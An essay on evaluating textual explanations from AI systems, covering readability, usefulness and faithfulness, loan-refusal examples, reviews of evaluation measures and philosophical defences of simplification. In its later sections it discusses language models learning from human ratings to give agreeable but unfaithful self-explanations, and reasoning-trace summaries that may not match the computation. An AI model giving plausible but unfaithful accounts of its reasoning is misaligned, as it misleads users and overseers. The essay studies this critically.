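# How to evaluate the quality of text-based explanations: readability, usefulness and transparency in tension

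## What a textual explanation is and the three things asked of it

A textual explanation is a sentence or passage that gives the reason for an AI system's particular output or for its general behavior. A bank's software may attach one to a loan refusal, a fact-checking tool may attach one to its verdict, and a chatbot will write one for almost any answer if asked. People need these explanations because they can't work out the reasons by inspecting the system directly. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) estimates that ResNet, an image classifier, uses about ten billion arithmetic operations and some 50 million learned numbers to label a single picture, and the language models behind today's chatbots are far larger.

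A one-paragraph explanation of a model has to leave out nearly all of how the model works. Researchers in explainable AI ask three things of such an explanation. It should be easy to read, help its reader do something, and let the reader know how the model really works. An explanation can do any one of these and fail at the others, and researchers have no agreed way to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

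### The kinds of text at issue

A *self-explanation* is a text in which a model explains its own output, such as a chatbot's reply when asked why it gave an answer. Lenders could use self-explanations too. The system in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) gives a language model the details of a loan application and instructs it to approve or deny the loan and to write a short paragraph justifying the decision to the loan officer. A separate prompt produces a version for the consumer. In the officer's version, the model writes the justification before it states the decision. Other systems state the decision first. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes models that predict and then explain, models that explain and then predict, and models that learn to produce the two together. The order matters because an explanation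 can influence the decision only if it doesn't come after it.

A *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the text a model produces before its final answer. Developers introduced it mainly to make models better at arithmetic and other problems with many steps, as Sun notes, and its use as an explanation is a by-product. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had DeepSeek R1, which makes its full trace available, solve mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They showed some participants the raw trace and others a summary of it by a second model, GPT-4o-mini. The summary is closer to what most users get, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to the paper, withhold the raw traces and display what seem to be summaries. Such a summary may not match the trace, which itself may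 not match the model's computation.

Older methods start from numbers. A *feature attribution* scores how much each input contributed to the output. SHAP, one of the most popular methods, calculates the score by adding the input to many combinations of the other inputs and averaging the difference it makes. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) presents one credit decision in three forms. The first is the bare SHAP values: +0.13 for the requested amount of 3,632 euros, −0.12 for the applicant's age of 22, −0.04 for renting, −0.03 for the purpose of the loan (a car) and −0.03 for being female. The second is a list, which states that the model predicts good credit risk and then gives the same numbers in five near-identical sentences. The third is a narrative, in which the amount "pushes the decision toward bad credit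 risk", the applicant's age counters it, and the smaller factors help make the final prediction good credit risk.

Cedro and Martens favour the narrative, which, unlike the list, makes clear whether a plus sign counts for or against the applicant. A reader of the list could easily think +0.13 counts in the applicant's favour. The caption over the example calls it a high-risk prediction, so the sign is evidently easy to misread. But in the narrative the model also starts with the amount and then turns to age, and SHAP values contain no such sequence. *How good is my story?* (2024) gives another example of added content. In a text about a football team, the team's many fouls lower its chances of an award "because aggressive play is generally not appreciated in football". The fouls and the direction of their effect can come from the numbers, but the remark about football comes from the language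 model that wrote the text.

Some texts describe a part of the model instead of a decision. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to write a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons, or small computing units, in the older model GPT-2. Most of the descriptions were poor, and OpenAI acknowledged that some neurons may do things no short description can capture. The newer *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes whole internal states. The researchers trained a copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to turn the model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass between its processing steps, into English. When they gave the model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the description of its state at the line break already mentioned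 a rabbit, and the model then ended the second line with "rabbit". When they rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted it back into activations and fed those to the model, the rhyme changed in roughly half the attempts. Yet the same description contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which does not appear in the couplet.

Researchers disagree about whether a model can describe its own workings unaided. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, hold that a language model has no access to the process behind its outputs, so its self-explanations are unlikely to be genuine introspection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite an experiment by Lindsey in which models could sometimes report the content of signals he had injected into their activations. This occasional success is enough to rule out the claim that models have no access at all,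 but not enough to make self-explanations dependable.

### Readability, usefulness and transparency

*Readability* is how easily the intended reader can follow the text, so it depends on who that reader is. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) give the example of a perfect explanation in Spanish for someone who knows only English. Gilpin and colleagues ask for descriptions simple enough for a person to understand, in words the user already knows. They also repeat a warning that human judges tend to prefer simple descriptions.

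*Usefulness* is how much the text improves what the reader can do. The reader may want to predict the model's next output, decide whether to accept this one, correct a mistake or contest a refusal, and a text can help with one of these tasks but be useless for another. A map of highlighted words may be all a developer needs to debug a system but mean little to someone who uses the system at work. Sun calls usefulness "utility", and Herrewijnen and colleagues call it "actionability". Schuff and colleagues point out that it differs from the reader's sense of having been helped.

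*Transparency* is how far the text lets the reader know how the model actually works. It requires faithfulness and enough completeness. *Faithfulness* is how closely the explanation matches what actually produced the output, and *completeness* is how much of that it covers. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) describes soundness, an older term for roughly the same thing as faithfulness, as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth".

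Gilpin and colleagues observe that one can explain a neural network completely by publishing every operation and every learned number in it. The result would be unreadable and would teach a reader almost nothing. Transparency towards a person therefore requires an explanation complete enough for that person's question, and how much is enough remains a judgement. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the model and necessarily loses information, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call a strictly faithful one a "unicorn". They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task or range of inputs.

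The labels vary from paper to paper. Jacovi and Goldberg list "fidelity", "accountability", "descriptive accuracy" and "transparency" among the names other authors use for faithfulness or something close to it. Gilpin and colleagues treat accuracy as part of completeness. The underlying distinction is stable enough to have reached official guidance. NIST (2021), the US standards institute, has four principles for explainable AI. One is that individual users should be able to understand explanations, and a separate one is that explanations should correctly reflect how the system generated its output.

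### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Plausibility* is how convincing or sensible an explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg wrote their paper largely to distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, because they found that many authors conflated the two and most never said which one they were aiming for. One of their examples is a system with an extra component that writes explanations and was trained on explanations written by people. The component learns to produce what a person would have written, but nothing in that training ties the text to the model's own decision process.

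Schuff and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that the two qualities are independent. An explanation correctly describes how system A reaches its decisions, and it also convinces the user. System B, which reaches its decisions differently, then replaces system A, but the explanation stays the same. The user finds it as convincing as before, but it is no longer faithful because it doesn't describe how system B works. Judging whether a text is faithful therefore requires examining the model, not just the text or its readers' reactions.

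An unfaithful explanation does harm when people act on it as if it were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. In their view, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case; an odd-looking one would at least put the judge on guard. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

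None of this depends on whether the model is right. If a model rejects a creditworthy borrower for a bad reason, a faithful explanation includes that reason, which the borrower needs to object to the decision.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful, though this separation is less clear. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though the highlighting does not reflect how the system reached them. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue instead that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The two positions concern different actions. The highlighting may help a user decide whether to accept an answer, but it does not help someone who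 wants to repair the system or get a decision changed, because that person has to know what the system actually did.

### A loan refusal in two versions

A hypothetical lending model illustrates these distinctions. It adds up points for four factors and approves any application that scores at least 65 out of 100. One applicant scores 40.

| Factor | Points | Maximum | Total if this factor alone rose to its maximum |
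|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 18 | 30 | 52 |
| Debt | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Credit history | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Postcode | 2 | 20 | 58 |
| All four | 40 | 100 | |

The lender can send a short text, "You were refused because your debt is too high," or a long one that lists all four factors with their points.

The short text is easy to read and sounds right. It also names a real factor, since the applicant lost 20 points for debt, more than for any other item. So the applicant pays off all their debt and applies again. They now get full marks for debt, but their total is only 60 and the lender refuses again. The applicant was 25 points short the first time, and improving any single item could have added at most 20.

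Whether the short text is unfaithful or merely incomplete depends on how one reads "because". If the sentence means only that debt counted against the applicant, it is true but leaves out three factors. Most people would also take it to mean that the loan would have gone through without the debt, which is false. This stronger reading is a claim about a *counterfactual*, a changed version of an input used to see whether the output changes. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) uses this idea to define a kind of explanation, a set of inputs that, when changed, results in a different decision. Changing this applicant's debt alone would not change the decision, but changing it along with any one of the other factors would, provided the other factor brings at least five more points.

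The long text is more transparent but less readable. It shows that the applicant scored only 2 of a possible 20 points for their postcode, a rule they may well want to contest. Some applicants may find the explanation less plausible because postcode seems an odd reason to mark down a borrower. They also have to do the sums themselves, which requires knowing the pass mark, and they learn nothing about how the model turned an income into 18 points.

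We can swap the model here too. Suppose the lender switches to a system that ignores debt and refuses everyone from certain postcodes, including this applicant's. The sentence about debt is as plausible as before, but debt is no longer even a factor in the decision.

Giving a few selected reasons for a refusal is an old practice. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes the notices that US credit laws require. These notices give the "principal reasons" for a refusal, in practice at most four, and leave out the other factors. A typical reason is "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", and the notice often omits how much more income the applicant would need. A counterfactual explanation would give a figure, such as $5,000 more.

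In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) found the loan applicant's problem in a test case based on the real admission rules for US public housing. A family has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in, either of which makes it ineligible. Google's model Gemma-4-12B, given the rules and the application in its prompt, explained the refusal by the assets alone and cited the correct regulation. If the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home. Each fact is enough for a refusal under the housing rules, whereas the loan model adds up points and no factor is large enough by itself, but the effect on the applicant is the same. Such cases are not rare under rules of this type. Arunkumar V checked every combination of circumstances possible under a simplified version of the housing rules. Of the 2,292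 combinations that lead to a refusal, 2,204 involve two or more reasons, and correcting only one would not have been enough in any of those, though these are counts of possible cases and not of actual families.

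## Reviews of the field: why there is no agreed measure

A lender choosing between the short refusal letter and the long one, or a researcher comparing two systems that write such letters, needs a way to score the letters. Several teams have reviewed the research literature to see how people do this. They found hundreds of measures, little agreement about which to use, and many papers with no proper test.

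### How researchers test explanations

*A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) covers 50 papers from the main language-technology conferences of the previous seven years. In 32 of them, the researchers had no standardized evaluation or only an informal one, which typically meant showing some explanations and discussing how well they matched human intuition. In twelve papers they compared the explanations with a reference answer, and in nine they asked between 1 and 25 people to judge them (a few papers did more than one of these). Danilevsky and colleagues found the lack of agreement on how to evaluate explanations unsurprising in such a young field.

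The field now has many measures. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,459 papers and kept the 362 that proposed a new measure or a variant of an existing one. It left out evaluation by people, so all the measures it covers can be calculated by a computer. The team sorted more than 400 measures into 41 groups. Eight groups are based on a single paper each, and the largest is based on 119. Faithfulness, which the team calls fidelity, gets the most attention, with 18 groups aimed at it directly and three more in part. Few of the measures come with a threshold for when an explanation is good enough.

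Of the 41 groups, 25 suit feature attributions, but the team found only two that researchers had already applied to explanations in natural language, and neither is specific to text. One checks whether similar inputs get similar explanations. The other compares explanations with the ones researchers think are right for a given data set. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that if people supplied the "right" explanations, a high score tends to reflect plausibility rather than faithfulness. They think another 15 groups could work for text but found no published attempts. They also advise evaluators to score the underlying numbers when software merely puts feature attributions into template sentences. Scoring only the numbers would miss faults in the wording, such as the ambiguous plus sign in Cedro and Martens' loan example.

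How often researchers test explanations on people is harder to determine. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database of research papers by keyword. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each explainability paper from three leading machine-learning conferences. An older survey by Nauta and colleagues, which Suh and colleagues cite, also covered leading AI conferences.

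| Review | Papers | Share with a test on people |
|---|---|---|
| Danilevsky and colleagues | 50, language technology | 18% |
| Nauta and colleagues | leading AI conferences | about 20% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617, from 2023 and 2024 | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254, all fields | 0.7% |

The lowest figure is probably much too low. Suh and colleagues counted only papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "human experiment" or "user evaluation", and their search terms don't cover "user study". Only 253 papers passed this filter. Of the 237 that were relevant, 128 (54%) included a test on people. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold undercount would put the overall share at only 7%. The 11% figure is also on the low side, because Moshkovitz and colleagues left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. A fair estimate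 for machine-learning conferences seems to be between one paper in ten and one in five. By comparison, 56% of the papers Moshkovitz and colleagues reviewed included a test of faithfulness.

Many of the tests on people are also weak. In 13 of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues confirmed, the researchers didn't report how many people took part, and in many they asked participants little more than whether they found the system explainable, yes or no. Studies that combine methods tend to measure more qualities. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 82 studies. Half were purely quantitative, using for instance questionnaires with rating scales, and measured about four qualities each. Studies that mixed methods, such as a questionnaire with an interview, measured almost seven.

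People who use explanation methods at work are in a similar position. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. About three quarters said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly, yet 15 said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. The sample is small and probably over-represents people who like these tools, which makes it more striking that so many didn't know how to check.

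### One name for many questions

Even when researchers ask people, two "readability" scores may measure different things. The best evidence comes from research on computer-generated text in general, such as summaries and dialogue. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 165 papers with human evaluations from the field's specialist conferences between 2000 and 2019. The papers contained 478 separate evaluations under 204 different names. The reviewers tried to work out what each evaluation had actually assessed, using the definitions, the questions put to the judges and other clues in the paper, and ended up with 71 distinct criteria.

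"Fluency" covered 15 different criteria or combinations of criteria, and "readability" covered 10. Some researchers who reported readability had asked about fluency, others about overall quality, and others about how useful the text was for a task. Researchers also used different names for the same criterion. When they asked whether a text correctly conveys the content of its input, they called this "correctness", "accuracy", "informativeness" or "clarity". Anyone who pools results by name will therefore combine results for different criteria and leave out results for the same criterion that were reported under another name.

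Howcroft and colleagues often had to guess what an evaluation had measured, so their exact counts are uncertain. The original researchers gave no definition of their criterion in 279 of the 478 evaluations, and in 311 they didn't print the question they put to the judges. When nine members of Howcroft's team labelled the criteria independently in a trial, their agreement was 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the five who agreed best reached only 0.25. Agreement was low partly because the team allowed several labels for one evaluation, which made exact matches less likely. But the labellers were specialists who often disagreed about what a paper had measured, and each paper still took them 25 to 30 minutes in the final round.

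Later work has the same gap. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 text-generation papers from 2020 to 2025. They checked a sample of 50 by hand and found that researchers stated which quality an automatic score was supposed to measure for only 21% to 36% of the scores they used. By 2025, more papers used an AI judge, a language model that grades text in place of a person, than used human evaluation (46% versus 43%).

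### Where the disagreement comes from

Better reporting would clear up some of this, but judging whether an explanation is faithful would still require knowing the model's real reasons, and usually nobody knows them. Dembinsky and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that identifies a bird, with a heat map showing the parts of the picture that supposedly decided the result. If the map highlights something odd, either the classifier relied on the wrong part of the picture or the map is wrong, and the viewer can't tell which.

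For lack of a better standard, researchers often compare explanations with human reasons. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a benchmark, HateExplain, whose annotators highlighted the words that justified their decisions about a text. Those highlights can serve as an answer key for explanations that also highlight words, but free-text explanations have no such key. The highlights also show why a person would make the decision, so if a model relies on an irrelevant cue and the explanation truthfully reports it, the explanation gets a low score. A real answer key exists mainly where somebody wrote the rules or built the data, as with the hypothetical lending model and its points.

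Quality also depends on who is reading and why. Danilevsky and colleagues compare two systems that solve mathematical word problems. One explains its answer by listing the operations it performed, and the other adds the reasoning behind them. The list may be enough for a technical user, but a student would want the reasoning too. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a heat map that correctly marks a lesion on a mammogram. A radiologist who had already found the lesion would learn nothing from the map about risk factors, the diagnosis or what to do next. Evaluators often ignore such differences. Herrewijnen and colleagues complain that studies of plausibility pay no attention to the reader's expertise. Suh and colleagues found many papers in which college students took part in the evaluation, and students are a doubtful substitute when the intended users are pilots or doctors.

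The choice of measure can also determine which explanation scores best, because the qualities vary independently. In Sun's experiments, some faithfulness measures were associated with reasoning traces that visibly fitted the answer better, and others with changes a reader would hardly notice. Sun concludes that faithfulness scores and plausibility to people need not improve together. Researchers test the faithfulness of heat maps by altering the input, scrambling the model's learned numbers or retraining the model, and Moshkovitz and colleagues note that a method may pass one of these tests and fail another.

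In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) tried to assess several qualities of explanations together. They built a filter that withholds a model's prediction when the explanation for it is poor, either because it doesn't reflect the model's reasoning or because it wouldn't satisfy the user. A computer can estimate the first fault from the model, but the second requires people's judgements, and the team collected five for each of 1,050 explanations. In a separate test with simulated judgements, the filter scored 0.94 on one standard data set at telling good explanations from bad, where 0.5 is chance. A filter built on an existing score of human preferences got 0.58. Part of that gap comes from the test's design, since the team counted an explanation as good only if it was faithful, stable and plausible, and gave their own filter measurements of the first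 two. The explanations were also feature attributions, not texts. Still, the result shows that a measure of one quality can be a poor substitute for an assessment of several.

Research communities have added to the disagreement by each keeping their traditional measures. Wardatzky, Inel and Bernstein, in *Toward Operationalizing a Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Recommender Systems Explanations*, observed this in 1,012 papers about systems that recommend products, films or news. Researchers who develop algorithms mostly evaluate how the system selects its reasons and the raw output it produces. Researchers who study users evaluate the finished explanation and its effects on people, but often with explanations they made up for the experiment. As a result, researchers rarely test a single method from start to finish. Algorithm researchers also often use customers' product reviews as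 the reference for a good explanation, but a review records what a customer, often one with a very strong opinion, thought of a product, not why the system recommended it.

Another problem with comparing a text to a reference is that several different texts can all be valid explanations. BLEU, a score from machine translation that some researchers also use for explanations, counts the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference. Yang and colleagues object that with only one reference, such scores penalize a good paraphrase. Valid explanations can also differ in content. In Arunkumar V's public housing case, a sentence about the family's home would be as true as one about its assets, but it would score badly if the reference mentioned only the assets. Asking people to judge the text avoids assuming one right answer, as Danilevsky and colleagues point out, but it brings back the question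 of which people to ask.

### Whether to expect a universal measure

A review can show which measures researchers use, but not which one is right. The most common group in Dembinsky and colleagues' collection compares explanations with a data set of known explanations. This is also the group that can reward an explanation for being plausible when it is not faithful, and it may be common simply because it is convenient. Dembinsky and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how the measures behave or when they contradict each other, and leave that to future work.

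In *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Speith and Langer (2023) allow that there may never be a "gold standard" for evaluating explanations, because the best procedure varies with the context and combines several methods. They separate three things one might evaluate: the information in the explanation, the understanding it produces, and the goals it serves, such as justified trust or better work. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the next. A user may be satisfied with an explanation and still answer questions about the system wrongly, or may trust the system more merely because it seems to have a justification.

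Moshkovitz and colleagues also reject a single universal benchmark, but they think researchers can still measure quality objectively once they fix the task, the readers and what counts as success. An automatic score would then be justified only if it predicted how well those readers do that task. This requirement matters because automatic scores often correlate only weakly with human ratings. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) offers a list of criteria as a remedy, and it also requires evaluators to settle the task, audience and goal before scoring.

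The two positions are compatible, but the second is more convincing for usefulness, because a lender could count how many loan applicants change the right things after reading a letter. Defining the group is harder. Wardatzky and colleagues report that the effects of explanations can differ between types of user, that researchers have found it hard to draw general conclusions about these differences, and that most study participants come from Western, educated, rich societies. So nobody knows in advance how narrow a group has to be before one result holds for all of it, and every new group may need its own study. Somebody also has to choose what counts as success. A lender might choose fewer complaints, which a soothing but misleading letter could achieve.

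Faithfulness doesn't depend on the reader in this way. If a letter gives debt as the reason for a refusal but the lender's system ignores debt, the letter is false for every applicant. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider faithfulness necessary in most cases, but make an exception for someone who only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output.

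## The argument that human judges favour simple explanations over transparent ones

Researchers can ask people to rate a model's explanations even when nobody knows the model's real reasons. In a short position paper, *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) argues that people may reward the wrong explanations. If readers like simple explanations, and a simple explanation has to omit or distort part of the truth about the model, then researchers who rely on ratings will end up with explanations that please readers but mislead them.

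### Herman's argument and its firmer restatement

Herman begins by distinguishing descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. A descriptive explanation is as faithful to the model as its form allows, whether that form is a single sentence or a list of three factors, while a persuasive one gives up some of this faithfulness to suit the reader. The two can be equally short. If the hypothetical lender's letter may name only one factor, a descriptive letter would name debt, which took 20 points off the applicant's score. A persuasive letter would name income, which took off 12, if applicants accept a refusal more calmly when income is mentioned.

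A person's rating of an explanation depends on the person as well as on the text, so an explanation that fits the reader's habits of thought can score higher than a more faithful one. Researchers then publish the methods that scored well, and others imitate them. After enough rounds of this, even if nobody intended to deceive, explanations would be well adapted to people's biases but no more faithful to the models they are supposed to explain.

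Herman made this argument tentatively. Scores from human evaluation "may be correlated" with how people think and what they prefer, and transparency is threatened only "if this is indeed the case". The paper relies on reasoning and reports no experiment. In October 2019 Herman withdrew it from arXiv, the online archive of research papers, citing dissatisfaction with the writing and presentation and hoping to submit a longer version in 2020. Herman did not retract the argument in the withdrawal note.

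By then, Gilpin and colleagues had published a firmer version, in which Herman notes that human evaluations imply "a strong and specific bias towards simpler descriptions". They dropped Herman's "if" and changed the abstract's "implicit cognitive bias" to a bias towards simplicity in particular. They cite only Herman's paper in support, so it is a mistake to read the sentence as an experimental finding.

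Gilpin and colleagues also consider it "fundamentally unethical" to win people's trust with a simplified account of a complex system when those people cannot see where the account falls short. They think it is worse if someone has optimized the explanation to hide undesirable features of the system. They recommend that systems also offer more detailed descriptions, and that evaluators consider the whole range of explanations from simple to complete.

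This claim has two conditions: the aim is to increase trust, and users can't see the limits. A lender that sends the short letter to keep complaints down meets both. A lender that sends it only because the law requires the main reasons doesn't meet the first, yet its letter misleads the applicant just as much. So the claim is a judgement on the lender's conduct and doesn't settle whether the letter itself is acceptable.

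### What the argument needs

Suppose the lender asks a panel to rate the two letters for clarity and satisfaction. The short letter gives a single sensible cause, the applicant's debt. The long one lists four scores and includes an odd remark about the applicant's postcode. The panel prefers the short letter, the lender adopts it and a competitor copies it. Nobody has checked what happens to an applicant who clears the debt, and the panel couldn't have, because the short letter leaves out the pass mark and the other three factors.

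This can happen widely only if raters prefer simple texts, raters don't notice what those texts leave out, and developers choose systems by the raters' scores. Each of these three conditions needs evidence.

Experiments on reader preference can test whether raters like simplicity if the researchers define it. A text can have few words, few causes or easy sentences, and it can have one of these without the others. Cedro and Martens' narrative version of a credit decision is easier to follow than their list partly because it adds a sequence that the numbers don't contain, so readers may like an explanation as much for what it adds as for what it leaves out.

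A preference for simplicity isn't necessarily a bias, either. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) draws on Miller's review of how people explain things to one another. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes out of very many, usually the ones that explain why this happened and not something else. A reader who prefers the short letter may just want the cause that matters. The preference becomes a bias when it persists even though the missing information would have helped, and a satisfaction score doesn't measure whether it would have.

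The claim that readers overlook what is missing is plausible, at least for outsiders, because an omitted reason gives them nothing to spot. People can often recognise a bad reason when an explanation states it. In one well-known case, an explanation showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and anyone could see that this was wrong. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, cites work by Slack and colleagues, who made two popular methods, SHAP and LIME, produce explanations that hid the feature with the most influence on the classification. An experienced loan officer would be more likely than an applicant to notice such an omission, since the officer may know that postcode affects the decision.

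The evidence that developers select systems by ratings is mixed. Far more machine-learning papers test faithfulness than test explanations on people, so formal ratings can't be the main factor in what gets published. But many researchers only discuss a few examples, which allows human taste to influence the selection without being recorded. Chatbot developers also train their models on people's ratings of answers, including explanations. This selects directly for what people prefer, so the argument seems strongest for self-explanations by chatbots, which did not exist in their present form when Herman wrote.

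The argument also depends on the assumption that the qualities readers like tend to make explanations less faithful. If those qualities were unrelated to faithfulness, selecting the texts with the highest ratings would leave average faithfulness about the same. Several philosophers deny that simplifying an explanation loses anything important, at least in many cases.

### Zerilli's defence of short explanations

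Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, accepts that explanations of complex models often sacrifice completeness, and sometimes faithfulness, to be understandable. Zerilli thinks this is broadly the right approach for someone who wants to judge whether a decision was justified. They need an explanation that is brief and allows reliable predictions of what the system would do, and in many cases that is enough.

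Part of the argument is an appeal to equal treatment of humans and machines. When a council bans tall buildings, people want to know the two or three considerations that weighed with the majority, such as a wish to protect local recreation areas. They don't ask for scans of the councillors' brains at the moment they voted. A neural network that takes over a human role is opaque in a similar way, so Zerilli sees no reason, other things being equal, to demand much more of it.

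Prediction distinguishes this view from accepting any pleasant story. Zerilli argues that to know why something was done, we need to know that the stated factors were really at work, and a sign of this is that we could predict the same outcome from them again. For example, an invented parole tool might rate offenders as high risk if their offence scores above 8 on a ten-point scale and they are older than 21, or if they have many previous offences or have behaved badly. Someone who knows these rules can predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence of seriousness 7 will count as low risk, even though the rules may leave out most of the tool's workings. Zerilli also cites a real risk-assessment tool that used 137 variables. Researchers could predict its results from just the offender's age and number of previous convictions.

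The short refusal letter fails this test because it leads the applicant to wrongly predict an approval once the debt is gone. Zerilli anticipates this kind of problem. When many features contribute about equally, a list that omits some may not support reliable predictions, but a complete list may no longer be easy to understand.

It is less clear how reliable the predictions must be. Zerilli asks for accuracy "significantly better than chance" and no worse than that of the reasons human officials give. Debt is worth up to 30 of the 100 points, so someone who knows only that debt counts could probably guess the lender's decisions somewhat better than chance. They would still be wrong about the case the applicant cares about, the same application with the debt cleared, so an explanation can support fairly accurate predictions on average without answering the applicant's question.

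Zerilli also assumes that the systems in question, networks trained to sort cases into categories, are "not sophisticated enough to harbour deceptive motivations". That is reasonable for a system that produces parole scores, but not for a language model that writes its own justification after training on what people like to read. Even without any motive to deceive, such a model may have learned to produce agreeable reasons. Zerilli limits the defence to judging decisions. Engineers need deeper explanations to repair or improve a system, as do reviewers faced with a correlation that nobody can make sense of.

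So Zerilli defends brevity, not the use of ratings. A rating panel measures whether the letter is easy to take in, but the predictions need a separate check.

### Falsehoods that help people understand

Some philosophers of science go further and hold that a false description can explain better than an accurate one. Catherine Elgin defends this view in *True Enough* (2017) and calls such descriptions "felicitous falsehoods". The standard example is the ideal gas law, which treats the molecules of a gas as if they did not interact. Real molecules do interact, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions barely affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. Physicists can learn from the false assumption that the interactions can be ignored under these conditions.

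*Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (Elgin, 2022) describes a model of water dripping from a tap that treats the water as a vertical line and ignores gravity. Someone who could calculate every detail of the real process might still not notice that gravity is irrelevant just as a drop breaks off, or that different liquids then take the same shape. "Too much information", Elgin writes, "is an impediment to understanding." If so, people may sometimes be right to prefer simple explanations.

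*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) applies this to AI. Its main example is LIME, which makes many slightly altered copies of an input, runs the original model on each one, and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs. Critics object that this weighted sum works quite differently from the original model and sometimes gives a different output, so it gives people only an illusion of understanding. Fleisher grants both facts but rejects the conclusion, because both are also true of the ideal gas law, which still helps people understand gases.

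According to Fleisher, a deliberate falsehood, or *idealization*, can make a model simple enough to grasp and can signal which features make no difference. It can also leave out features that do make a difference but distract from the pattern of interest. For example, biologists use a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing population to explain why vampire bats share food. Sexual reproduction matters a great deal to real bats, but including it would make it harder to see how sharing benefits them in the long run. Similarly, LIME ignores what would happen if a loan applicant's details changed drastically, because advice about a small change in income is more useful to the applicant.

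The signalling depends on the reader, however. Fleisher says that any competent user will recognize such a flagrant falsehood as deliberate. A physicist knows that molecules interact, so she can recognize a model that ignores this as an idealization. When LIME explains an image classification, it greys out the parts it treats as unimportant, so a viewer can see what the explanation leaves out. A sentence that mentions only debt doesn't show the applicant that the writer has treated income, credit history and postcode as if they didn't matter. Putting an explanation into words can therefore remove the signal that made the idealization safe.

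Fleisher defends only some simplifications. If a lender owes an applicant a justification and gives low income as the reason, low income must have driven the decision. Fleisher also concedes that current methods often identify different features as the most important, and that successful uses may be rare for now. Fleisher claims that nothing in principle prevents a simplified model from giving real understanding.

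Potochnik's *Abandoning Veritism* reports that both sides of the wider debate about false assumptions also require some accuracy. Potochnik argues that false assumptions contribute to understanding because they are false, while opponents say they only help people reach true explanations. On Potochnik's view, a gas needn't consist of non-interacting particles, as the ideal gas law assumes, but the law must approximately describe the gas's behavior.

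### Simplified models taken for explanations

Mittelstadt and colleagues also compare AI explanations to scientific models, but they find the comparison worrying. A simplified model is useful to people who know where it is inaccurate. Engineers know that Newton's physics is good enough for much everyday engineering, but that GPS satellites would be too inaccurate without corrections from general relativity. A lay person given a simplified model of a lending system as an "explanation" doesn't know where that model is inaccurate. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that most current methods produce, at best, explanations that are "locally reliable but globally misleading".

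One of their examples, borrowed from Miller, shows how this happens. Someone believes a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. Learning that it has three wings wouldn't change their mind, since it has probably lost one, but two wings might suggest a fly. They would call it a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings. No single number for the importance of wings can capture all this. The loan decision is similar. The lender only adds up points, but because there is a pass mark, the value of clearing the debt depends on the other factors.

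They are also concerned about motives. The person giving an explanation may want trust, while the person receiving it wants to know what went wrong. A lender can choose a reason that discourages the applicant from contesting the refusal. The sentence about debt would do this well, because it is true in a weak sense, sounds responsible and draws attention away from the postcode. So an explanation can persuade in Herman's sense without saying anything false.

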